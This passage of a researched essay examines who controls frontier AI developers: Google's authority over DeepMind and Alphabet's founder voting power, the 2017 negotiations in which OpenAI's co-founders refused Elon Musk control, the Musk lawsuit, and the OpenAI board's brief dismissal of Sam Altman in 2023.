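Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI with Hoffman. In March 2024, Microsoft's chief executive hired him to run Microsoft AI. His move from one technology giant to another did nothing to put AGI beyond the control of a single corporation.

The promise of an ethics board was hard to enforce because, after a sale, the buyer is effectively on both sides of the agreement. If Google had set up a weak board, DeepMind might have had grounds to complain, but Google could choose the directors who would decide whether to do so. The former shareholders might have been able to sue if the contract allowed it, but they already had their money, and a court would struggle to put a price on a missing ethics board. The public, which the board was supposed to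 protect, was not a party to the sale.

Google could also keep the promise formally with almost any committee, including one full of its own executives. Ben & Jerry's got much firmer terms from Unilever, and Unilever still prevailed over the Israeli licence. To do better, DeepMind's founders would have needed outsiders with a legal right to block particular uses of the technology, and a rule that Google couldn't change by itself. The best time to negotiate for both was before the sale, when the founders could still refuse to sell.

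### Staff objections and the Pentagon deal

Google's pledge on weapons is easier to follow than its ethics board because Google made the pledge in public. In 2018, after a backlash over a defence contract called Project Maven, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that language in February 2025. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Google didn't need anyone else's consent to make the pledge, remove it or sign the deal.

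More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after lobbying internally for months without success.

Independence would have let DeepMind decide for itself whether to sign the deal, but it might still have signed. OpenAI, which no technology giant owns, signed a similar one. Refusing could also have brought penalties. After Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products.

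In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff began a union drive, the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier AI developer. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the company would negotiate in good faith. The two sides have already disagreed about which staff the union should cover.

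A union could make the threat to leave more effective, because people mostly leave one at a time and for different reasons. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Employees blamed the wider run of departures on poaching by rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. Losses like these hurt Google, but they don't put pressure on it to change any particular policy, and it has responded with retention bonuses.

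### Who can overrule DeepMind's head

DeepMind's head now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the change on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google didn't replace him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, runs the laboratory as a senior vice president.

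A chairman usually leads the board that hires and fires the chief executive. Hassabis's new job looks weaker. He said in a statement quoted by Observer that he would work with Pichai on strategy and "advise" DeepMind's leaders.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and took away some of the laboratory's independence. One of them called it a small step in a gradual trend. Google disputes this. Its spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis was taking on an expanded role. Hassabis said he wanted time for the big picture. The reporting line matters more here than his reasons, because Pichai can withdraw any autonomy he grants.

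DeepMind's head has a boss who can overrule him, unlike the heads of some of its competitors, so in one respect this is the opposite of one-person control. A boss can also correct mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August, and engineers blamed a failure to prioritise coding. Google released four new Gemini models in the following months and caught up with its rivals. But Pichai is responsible for the performance of a business, so he has more reason to intervene when a model is late than when it is unsafe.

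Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, who is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten board candidates, seven of them as independent. The other three are Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The board says it oversees the company's approach to responsible AI, and in October 2025 it created a risk and compliance committee composed only of independent directors. Shareholders elect every director each year and can remove any of them with or without cause.

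Page and Brin can elect or reject the entire board if they agree with each other. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, and at the time of the June 2026 annual meeting they controlled 52.7% of all the votes. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a candidate to win a majority of the votes present. Holders of 91.3% of the votes took part, so Page and Brin had about 57.7% of the votes that counted.

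Other shareholders have tried to reduce Page and Brin's voting control. In one undated proposal, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, shareholders asked the board to phase in one vote per share within seven years. According to the proposal, the founders held 52% of the votes with less than 11% of the stock, and their voting power has barely changed since. The 2026 ballot again included a proposal for one vote per share, and another on the board's oversight of AI, according to Boardroom Alpha, which tracks company boards. The board opposed all ten shareholder proposals, and all ten failed. Even if a proposal had passed, it would only have been a request to the board, and Page and Brin's majority lets them block any change to the charter.

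Employees don't gain votes through Alphabet's stock plan either. In June shareholders approved another 200 million Class C shares for the plan, and Class C shares carry no vote at the annual meeting.

Brin also has considerable practical influence. He came out of retirement to work on Google's AI, and one engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View in 2025 to be closer to the company's leadership, particularly Brin, according to Morris's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times interview. Kavukcuoglu said in the interview that reaching AGI first was the laboratory's constant aim, and that Google would not entirely give up human oversight as its models help to improve themselves. Pichai could overrule Kavukcuoglu if he changed his mind about oversight, but the other shareholders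 wouldn't have the votes to stop Page and Brin if they changed their minds.

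## OpenAI in 2017: the founders refuse to give Musk control

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop any one company or person from controlling AGI. Less than two years after announcing OpenAI, they came close to giving that control to Elon Musk. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and needed far more money than its donors were giving. Musk, its main donor, agreed that it needed a for-profit company, but he wanted most of the shares, the chief executive's job and a majority on the first board. His co-founders refused in September 2017, and he left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

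Many of the emails from these negotiations became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI has also published emails itself, in posts that argue its side of the case, so its commentary deserves more caution than the emails do.

### The fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, an edition of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that republishes company emails from court records. Altman suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. According to Time (2026), he was concerned that Google would develop powerful AI and other billionaires would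 control it.

Musk was particularly afraid of DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He also worried that Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Hassabis and his co-founders had their own objections to a single corporation controlling AGI, so each group mainly feared control by others.

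The first plans for OpenAI still left the largest decisions to very few people. In June 2015 Altman proposed a group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to the whole proposal, including Altman's view that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't be one of the five.

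By November the plan was a nonprofit board of Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to the emails that OpenAI (2024) published. Neither of Altman's plans gave anyone outside the group the power to replace its members.

### Why the founders wanted a company

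By 2017 the founders thought they needed much more computing power. In July Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He believed the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. Musk, the main donor, gave $38 million over OpenAI's first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so Sutskever's upper limit was more than 250 times Musk's donations.

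On 13 July Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, about a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely right at the start but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever felt the same. A week later Brockman sketched a path in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company for AI research and hardware, and at some unknown date a government project.

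On 11 August OpenAI's system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that the win was the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

The founders and Musk mostly agreed about having a company but disagreed about who would control it. According to notes of a September call, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk spoke of moving from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would take the form of a corporation, and he wanted the nonprofit to continue in some form.

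### The founders' terms in August

On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted, based on a conversation with them over the weekend. It listed seven unanswered questions. Under the question of how long Musk's control would last, she wrote that "an ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control" over AGI seemed non-negotiable.

Zilis was interpreting what two people had told her, and she said she wasn't advocating any of it. The demand she described was also more modest than the quotation suggests. In her next sentence, she wrote that it would be met by a guarantee that power over the company would be distributed after the first two to three years, whatever happened to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman in the meantime.

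The founders were therefore prepared to let Musk run the company at first. Zilis listed terms that she thought would settle their concerns:

- Musk could have nearly full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, or less control if he spent less time.
- A group broader than Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could overrule him in extreme cases.
- There would be "an ironclad 2-3yr minority control agreement", which, read with the rest of the email, probably means that Musk would drop to a minority position after two or three years.

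Brockman and Sutskever linked control to time because they feared ordinary mistakes. They thought that if Musk spent too little time with them, he wouldn't learn enough to make the right decisions.

They had some reason to think that two or three years was safe. Sutskever had written in July that there might be a real chance of "waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment in as little as four years, which meant 2021. Musk's initial period of control would have ended in 2019 or 2020. That is a thin margin for such an uncertain forecast, and the arrangement would have been safe only if Musk did nothing irreversible in the first years.

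The founders also disagreed with Musk about money, but they gave way more easily than they did about control. Brockman's instinct was to split the shares equally. Zilis told Musk that she disagreed and that Brockman was open to other ways of dividing them. The terms she proposed gave Brockman and Sutskever stakes somewhat larger than a tenth of Musk's.

Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying. He said he had had enough and told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company. The talks continued anyway.

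### Musk's terms in September

An equal split was soon no longer an option. In messages on 4 September, Brockman and Zilis discussed Musk's insistence on 50–60% of the shares and his board representation, which at that point was to be three seats or a quarter of the total, whichever was larger.

Musk asked for more in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats, which the ordinary shareholders would elect. Investors in the first funding round would appoint "four (not three)", and Musk would hold a large majority of that round. With three seats each, neither side could have outvoted the other, but a fourth would have given Musk a majority.

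Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to 12 people, or probably 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". The next table assumes that Musk controls his four seats, that the other directors are independent of him, and that the board decides ordinary business by majority vote.

| Directors on the board | Musk's share of seats | Votes for a majority | Votes Musk needs from others | Votes needed to add another director |
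|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 9 | 5 | 15 |

Musk would lose his majority as soon as an eighth director joined. He calculated that on a board of 16, he and his three co-founders would together have seven votes. If everyone else they had invited was against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose". On that reading, his proposal was generous, because he would have control for a short time and then be easy to outvote on a large board.

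Musk also proposed that the board could add a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that would have meant six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked an eighth director and preserved his majority for as long as he liked. The same rule would have applied to removing directors, so his co-founders couldn't have removed his appointees either.

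The rule also weakens the assumption that later directors would be independent, because Musk could keep anyone he strongly disliked off the board. Any two of the co-founders could also block a candidate, but they had much less reason than Musk to want the board to stay small.

Musk didn't expect to appoint his four directors immediately. The delay would have made the arrangement feel more equal at first, but he could have filled the seats whenever he wanted a majority.

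In the messages of 4 September, Zilis had asked what power the shares would carry if the board held all the power. They would have carried considerable power, because with a majority of both the shares and the board, Musk could have approved a merger or changed the charter, unless the charter gave the other shareholders special protection.

On 15 September, before anyone had accepted his terms, Musk had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. According to OpenAI, Musk had also insisted on being chief executive.

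In OpenAI's account, Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past. He also said he needed and deserved a majority of the shares, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. He asked his co-founders to check references with people who had worked closely with him. One of them pointed out that his Mars plans had also begun as philanthropy and turned commercial.

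### The email of 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that while considering their final commitment the day before, they had realised they had made a mistake.

They told Musk that they wanted to work with him so badly that they would give up their shares and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. As an example, they said he had insisted on the title of chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had told them he hated the job.

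They then pointed out that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which Musk feared Hassabis could create. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could build one in which he couldn't. This argument would apply equally to a founder with excellent intentions.

The founders had a smaller worry about Musk's other businesses. OpenAI was considering buying Cerebras, a chip company, and they expected Musk to make the purchase through Tesla. They objected that Tesla had a duty to maximize returns for its shareholders, which was not OpenAI's mission.

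In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they hadn't "been able to fully trust" Altman's judgements during the negotiations, because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed over time, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

Yet they also gave Altman credit for resisting Musk. They wrote that they had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI in the long term, while Altman stood his ground. They thought the nonprofit had succeeded because it included both men, with Altman as a genuine counterbalance to Musk. But this meant their main protection against one person's control was another person whose motives they couldn't explain, and it wasn't clear who would counterbalance Altman if Musk left.

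They also blamed themselves. They hadn't pushed harder on control because they expected their shares to be valuable within two or three years. This suggests that the prospect of money can weaken founders and employees as a check on power, since it distracted even two people who cared about the problem.

Musk answered the email nine minutes later, according to the timestamps in the court's copy. He called it the final straw and told the other founders to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Less than an hour later, he added that his earlier offer no longer stood. Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

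Altman wasn't happy either. Two days after the email, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and found some of their messages childish. He planned to step away for ten days to think about how much he wanted to work with them.

### Why a promise was not enough

Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI and that his initial control would end quickly. The founders wanted a binding agreement because they expected his intentions to change as the company succeeded. Control of a company close to AGI is much harder to give up than control of a small laboratory.

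Under Musk's terms, he would also keep control by default until his appointees voted to admit another director. A contract with a fixed end date would end his control unless the others agreed to an extension. Either arrangement could produce the same 16-person board, but under his terms Musk could prevent that if he changed his mind.

Musk answered that his co-founders could always leave, which he called their greatest power. Brockman and Sutskever disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. DeepMind's founders had the same problem with Google. In 2017 OpenAI's researchers could still seriously damage the company by resigning, but this power would shrink as it accumulated computers, models and staff who could replace them.

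The non-solicit agreement that the founders were considering would have further weakened a founder's threat to resign. Such agreements usually stop people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues, and the threat is much weaker if the founder can't take the research team along.

Somebody has to be willing to sue to enforce a contract, and a lawsuit can take years. If the date were only in the company's charter, Musk could try to amend the charter while he still had a majority of the board and the shares. To prevent that, the founders would have needed a personal agreement with Musk, or a class of shares with a veto over the change. Zilis's phrase about what happened to the three founders suggests that the guarantee also had to work even if all of them had died, resigned or lost their jobs.

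### From the refusal to Musk's departure

Musk soon asked for more power over the nonprofit instead. According to OpenAI's 2026 account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for some period, and sign a non-solicit agreement. The promise not to quit would have temporarily removed their power to leave, which Musk had recently described as their best protection. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to these terms.

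Musk's funding gave him considerable practical control whatever the board decided. Brockman's notes from November record Musk saying he had provided 70% of the cash contributions. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding during the negotiations, and LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations. Without Hoffman's money, the founders might have had to choose between accepting Musk's terms and running out of money.

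Brockman's notes also suggest that principle was not the founders' only reason for refusing Musk. By November he and Sutskever had concluded that they wanted a for-profit company. They were afraid to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would turn out to be a lie if they started a company three months later. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be morally bankrupt to convert the nonprofit without Musk.

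Musk's lawyers obtained these notes for the lawsuit and quoted the most damaging lines. OpenAI published longer extracts and says that Brockman and Sutskever were still willing to work within a nonprofit if it could raise enough money. The longer extracts support that, but they also show that the founders, besides fearing a dictatorship, had a financial and practical interest in a company without Musk.

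Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He later forwarded an email in which Andrej Karpathy, whom he had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, suggested using Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow". Musk's co-founders didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk resigned in February 2018.

The merger proposal shows how much power the previous year's terms would have given Musk. If the founders had accepted his September offer and he had still held his majority four months later, he would have had enough votes to approve, on OpenAI's side, a merger with his own car company. A court might have examined the deal because he was on both sides of it, but his co-founders couldn't have voted it down. The founders' August terms would have offered little more protection. Musk would still have been in his two or three years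 of near-full control, so only the emergency power to overrule him could have prevented the deal.

In March 2019 OpenAI, without Musk, created a for-profit arm to raise money without giving investors control. The arm capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. No founder had a majority of the shares or a right to appoint most of the directors.

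### What the witnesses told the court in 2026

At the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, Altman told the jury that Musk had opened the 2017 talks by demanding 90% of the shares, and that he had talked about control passing to Musk's children. OpenAI had given a similar account in January, writing that Musk surprised his co-founders during a discussion of succession by talking about his children controlling AGI.

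The 90% figure is much higher than the 50–60% in the messages of 4 September. Both may be right, since an opening demand usually falls during a negotiation. The remark about his children matters more to control. Musk may have said it casually, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in repeating it. But if he meant it, he was asking the founders to accept successors they hadn't chosen, a risk that a guarantee lasting beyond the original founders was supposed to remove.

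Brockman's strongest evidence is the notes and messages he wrote in 2017. They are more valuable than anyone's memory after nine years because he wrote them before there was a lawsuit. They support both OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted a majority and Musk's claim that his co-founders weren't fully open with him.

Musk answered that his stake would have been diluted as new investors came in. This is plausible for the shares themselves. A holder of 55% drops to half once the company issues ten new shares for every hundred existing ones, and a company that needed billions would soon have issued more than that. A holder of 90% drops to half after eighty new shares for every hundred. Musk's email of 13 September, in which he promised that his control would change quickly, also supports his answer.

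But diluting Musk's shares wouldn't have taken away any of his four board seats. They would have become a minority only if the board grew, and his own appointees could prevent that. New investors might have refused to invest without a board seat, which would have pressured him to let the board grow. Musk was unusually able to resist such pressure, though. He told Brockman he could raise large sums for Tesla within a week.

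The lawyers largely presented the case as a choice between Musk's honesty and Altman's. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jurors that OpenAI couldn't win if they didn't believe Altman, and cited the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023 as evidence against him. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that no document or other witness corroborated Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Neither man's honesty decides the question of control in 2017, because Musk's own email set out the four seats and the initial control, and a reader can work out the rest from the voting rule.

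### The verdict and the appeal

Musk accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's charitable purpose and profiting unfairly from it. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously rejected his claims because he had sued too late. The jury didn't rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

The first question on the jurors' form was whether Musk had missed the legal deadline to sue. If he had, they were to skip the underlying accusation. They answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). They found that any harm to Musk had come before the relevant dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third.

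Timing was a problem for Musk because OpenAI had sent him a draft of its announcement before it launched the for-profit arm in 2019. He asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made the final decision. She accepted the verdict and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose. The jury also didn't decide whose account of the 2017 negotiations was accurate, so the verdict doesn't show whether the founders were right to refuse Musk control.

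Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Ordinarily he would have to wait, because the judge had split the case in two and the second part was unfinished. On 19 May he asked her to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. She had not issued one, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, as of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis that follows the case into August 2026.

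Reports that the dispute had already reached the Ninth Circuit are about a different lawsuit. In July Musk's company xAI appealed the dismissal of its claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

In the unfinished part of Musk's own case, he and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by restricting investors from backing competitors and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce, but she hasn't dismissed them. OpenAI has its own claims against Musk and xAI, which they deny. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, including the claims on which Musk wants to appeal.

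## OpenAI in 2023: a board dismisses the chief executive and loses

After Musk left, OpenAI had a nonprofit board that no founder dominated. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and by 21 November it had agreed to take him back. The directors had enough votes, and the law firm that later reviewed their decision found that they were entitled to make it. They lost because the company's staff and its main funder wouldn't accept the decision.

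### A board with no duty to make a profit

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, as a partnership. The nonprofit ran it as general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners with a claim on the profits. According to OpenAI (2019), the nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the company's first duty was to OpenAI's charter, a statement of its mission. Investors and employees all signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and the paperwork opened with a boxed warning about this.

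OpenAI capped what its first investors could earn at 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had built AGI and captured a large part of the world economy. Below the cap, investors still had the usual reasons to want fast growth. Griffin (2025), in *Who should control AI?*, writes that the nonprofit worried about this incentive after the launch of ChatGPT, because the structure still rewarded risky, profit-driven releases until the cap took effect.

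The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to TIME. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains that they owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. They could therefore lawfully make a choice that wiped out most of the company's value. OpenAI had described such a choice in 2019, when it said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

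Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* *Non-profit motives*, an article written just after the dismissal, reports that a majority of the directors could add or remove members and that the board was "answerable only to itself". The board was about as formally independent of investors as a board can be. OpenAI kept this arrangement until it restructured in October 2025.

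### Four votes out of six

In 2019 the board had eight directors, five of whom didn't work for OpenAI. By November 2023 it had six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were founders and employees. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University.

Dismissing Altman took four of the board's six votes, so the three independent directors needed a founder to join them. Sutskever's vote gave them exactly four. On the larger board of 2019, the five outsiders could have dismissed Altman without a founder's vote.

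Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page memo with evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty. He confirmed under oath that he had sent it only to the independent directors (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). In testimony quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, he said he feared that if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

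Secrecy was a reasonable precaution because the board had exactly four votes to dismiss Altman, and he needed to change only one mind to keep his job. But it also left the people whose cooperation the board would need the next day, including Microsoft and most of the staff, with no knowledge of its reasons.

### Friday: the vote and the silence

In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the board gave one reason for dismissing Altman, which was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job at the company.

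Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), citing The Information, reported that three more people were leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Microsoft didn't initially oppose the board. It said in a statement that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien 2023, Associated Press). But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had known nothing in advance. He testified in 2026 that a director should have contacted him first and that he couldn't get clear answers afterwards about the board's reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft first wanted to know whether there had been fraud, a security problem or an ethical violation.

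The dismissal was valid without any public explanation. But employees and investors had to decide quickly whether to support the new leadership, and the board had given them only one vague phrase of explanation, while Altman's side was talking to them constantly. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

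Altman has said that he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought back. But according to the New Yorker, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house, and his phone records show that he spent more than 12 hours a day on calls. Sutskever told the court that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend.

### The weekend: no chief executive would support the decision

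A board that dismisses a chief executive needs somebody else to run the company. Murati was chief executive until 19 November and spent that time pushing for Altman and Brockman to return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. He threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

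The directors had some reason to expect Murati's support when they chose her. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She agreed with many of the directors' complaints but still thought the dismissal was a disaster.

The remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The merger might have solved the directors' problem, since Anthropic had its own managers and researchers. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea. Toner has publicly disputed his memory of the talks, denying both that she arranged the call with Anthropic and that the other directors favoured a merger.

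### Microsoft's job offer

Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. According to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Nadella testified that he had offered to create a project for them and any employees who left. He wanted to keep them from starting a new company or joining a competitor.

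This offer strengthened the employees' threat to resign. When DeepMind's founders considered leaving Google, they needed someone else to pay for staff and computers. OpenAI's employees could go together to Microsoft, which could pay for both and already supplied most of what they used. Because Microsoft had made leaving easy, it didn't have to threaten to turn off OpenAI's computers or stop its payments.

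*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. That may be true, since Microsoft had a great deal to protect. According to GeekWire, Nadella had called its investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. In January 2023 Microsoft's president had told its board that the $13 billion investment could return $92 billion. But whether or not Nadella intended it, the job offer weakened OpenAI's directors, because they could no longer assume that dismissing Altman would leave them with a working company.

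### The letter from the staff

More than 700 employees, nearly the whole company, signed an open letter demanding that the directors who had dismissed Altman reinstate him and resign. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft.

Most of them had a financial reason to sign. TIME reports that OpenAI was valued at more than $80 billion at the time and that its staff held valuable equity. Press reports from that month also described a plan to let employees sell some of their shares to outside investors. Employees could hope to make that sale soon if Altman came back, and might have got nothing for their shares if the company collapsed.

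This reason to sign grew stronger as more colleagues signed. An employee who refused might have ended up almost alone at a company with worthless shares, while one who signed had a good chance of keeping the shares, or of getting a job at Microsoft if that failed. So the letter doesn't show how many employees would have supported Altman if they had expected the company to survive without him.

The warning in the purple box did not help the directors. Employees who signed those papers had accepted that they might lose their stake for the sake of the mission, without agreeing to keep working for OpenAI if that happened.

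Sutskever signed the letter too. He said he did it to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. His motive may not have been mainly financial, since he had voted for the dismissal only days earlier despite holding a large stake. (It was worth about $7 billion by May 2026.)

Even without Sutskever, the directors could legally have refused. With Altman and Brockman off the board, the three independent directors were a majority of its four members. They could have kept control of the nonprofit, its contracts and its code indefinitely, but almost nobody would have been left to do the work.

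### The return and the changed board

On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined.

Altman and Microsoft both had some influence over who joined the new board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman about his conditions for returning. According to Luciano-Adams, these included removing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval. Altman answered that the outgoing board had technically dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its own replacement. This is legally correct, but the directors rehired him and appointed the new board under the threat of mass resignations.

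In messages shown at the trial, Nadella objected to two possible directors, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Microsoft still had no vote, but it had more say over the new directors than most minority shareholders get.

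The nonprofit still controlled the company, and a majority of directors could still dismiss the chief executive. But anyone joining the board now knew that most of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman had lost their seats. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

### What the former directors and executives said

Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all testified in 2026 that Altman had misled people, though they drew different conclusions about what the board should have done.

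Toner said that Sutskever had first come to her with his worries. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. She told SRF that she found out about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter, an example of how little the board knew. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

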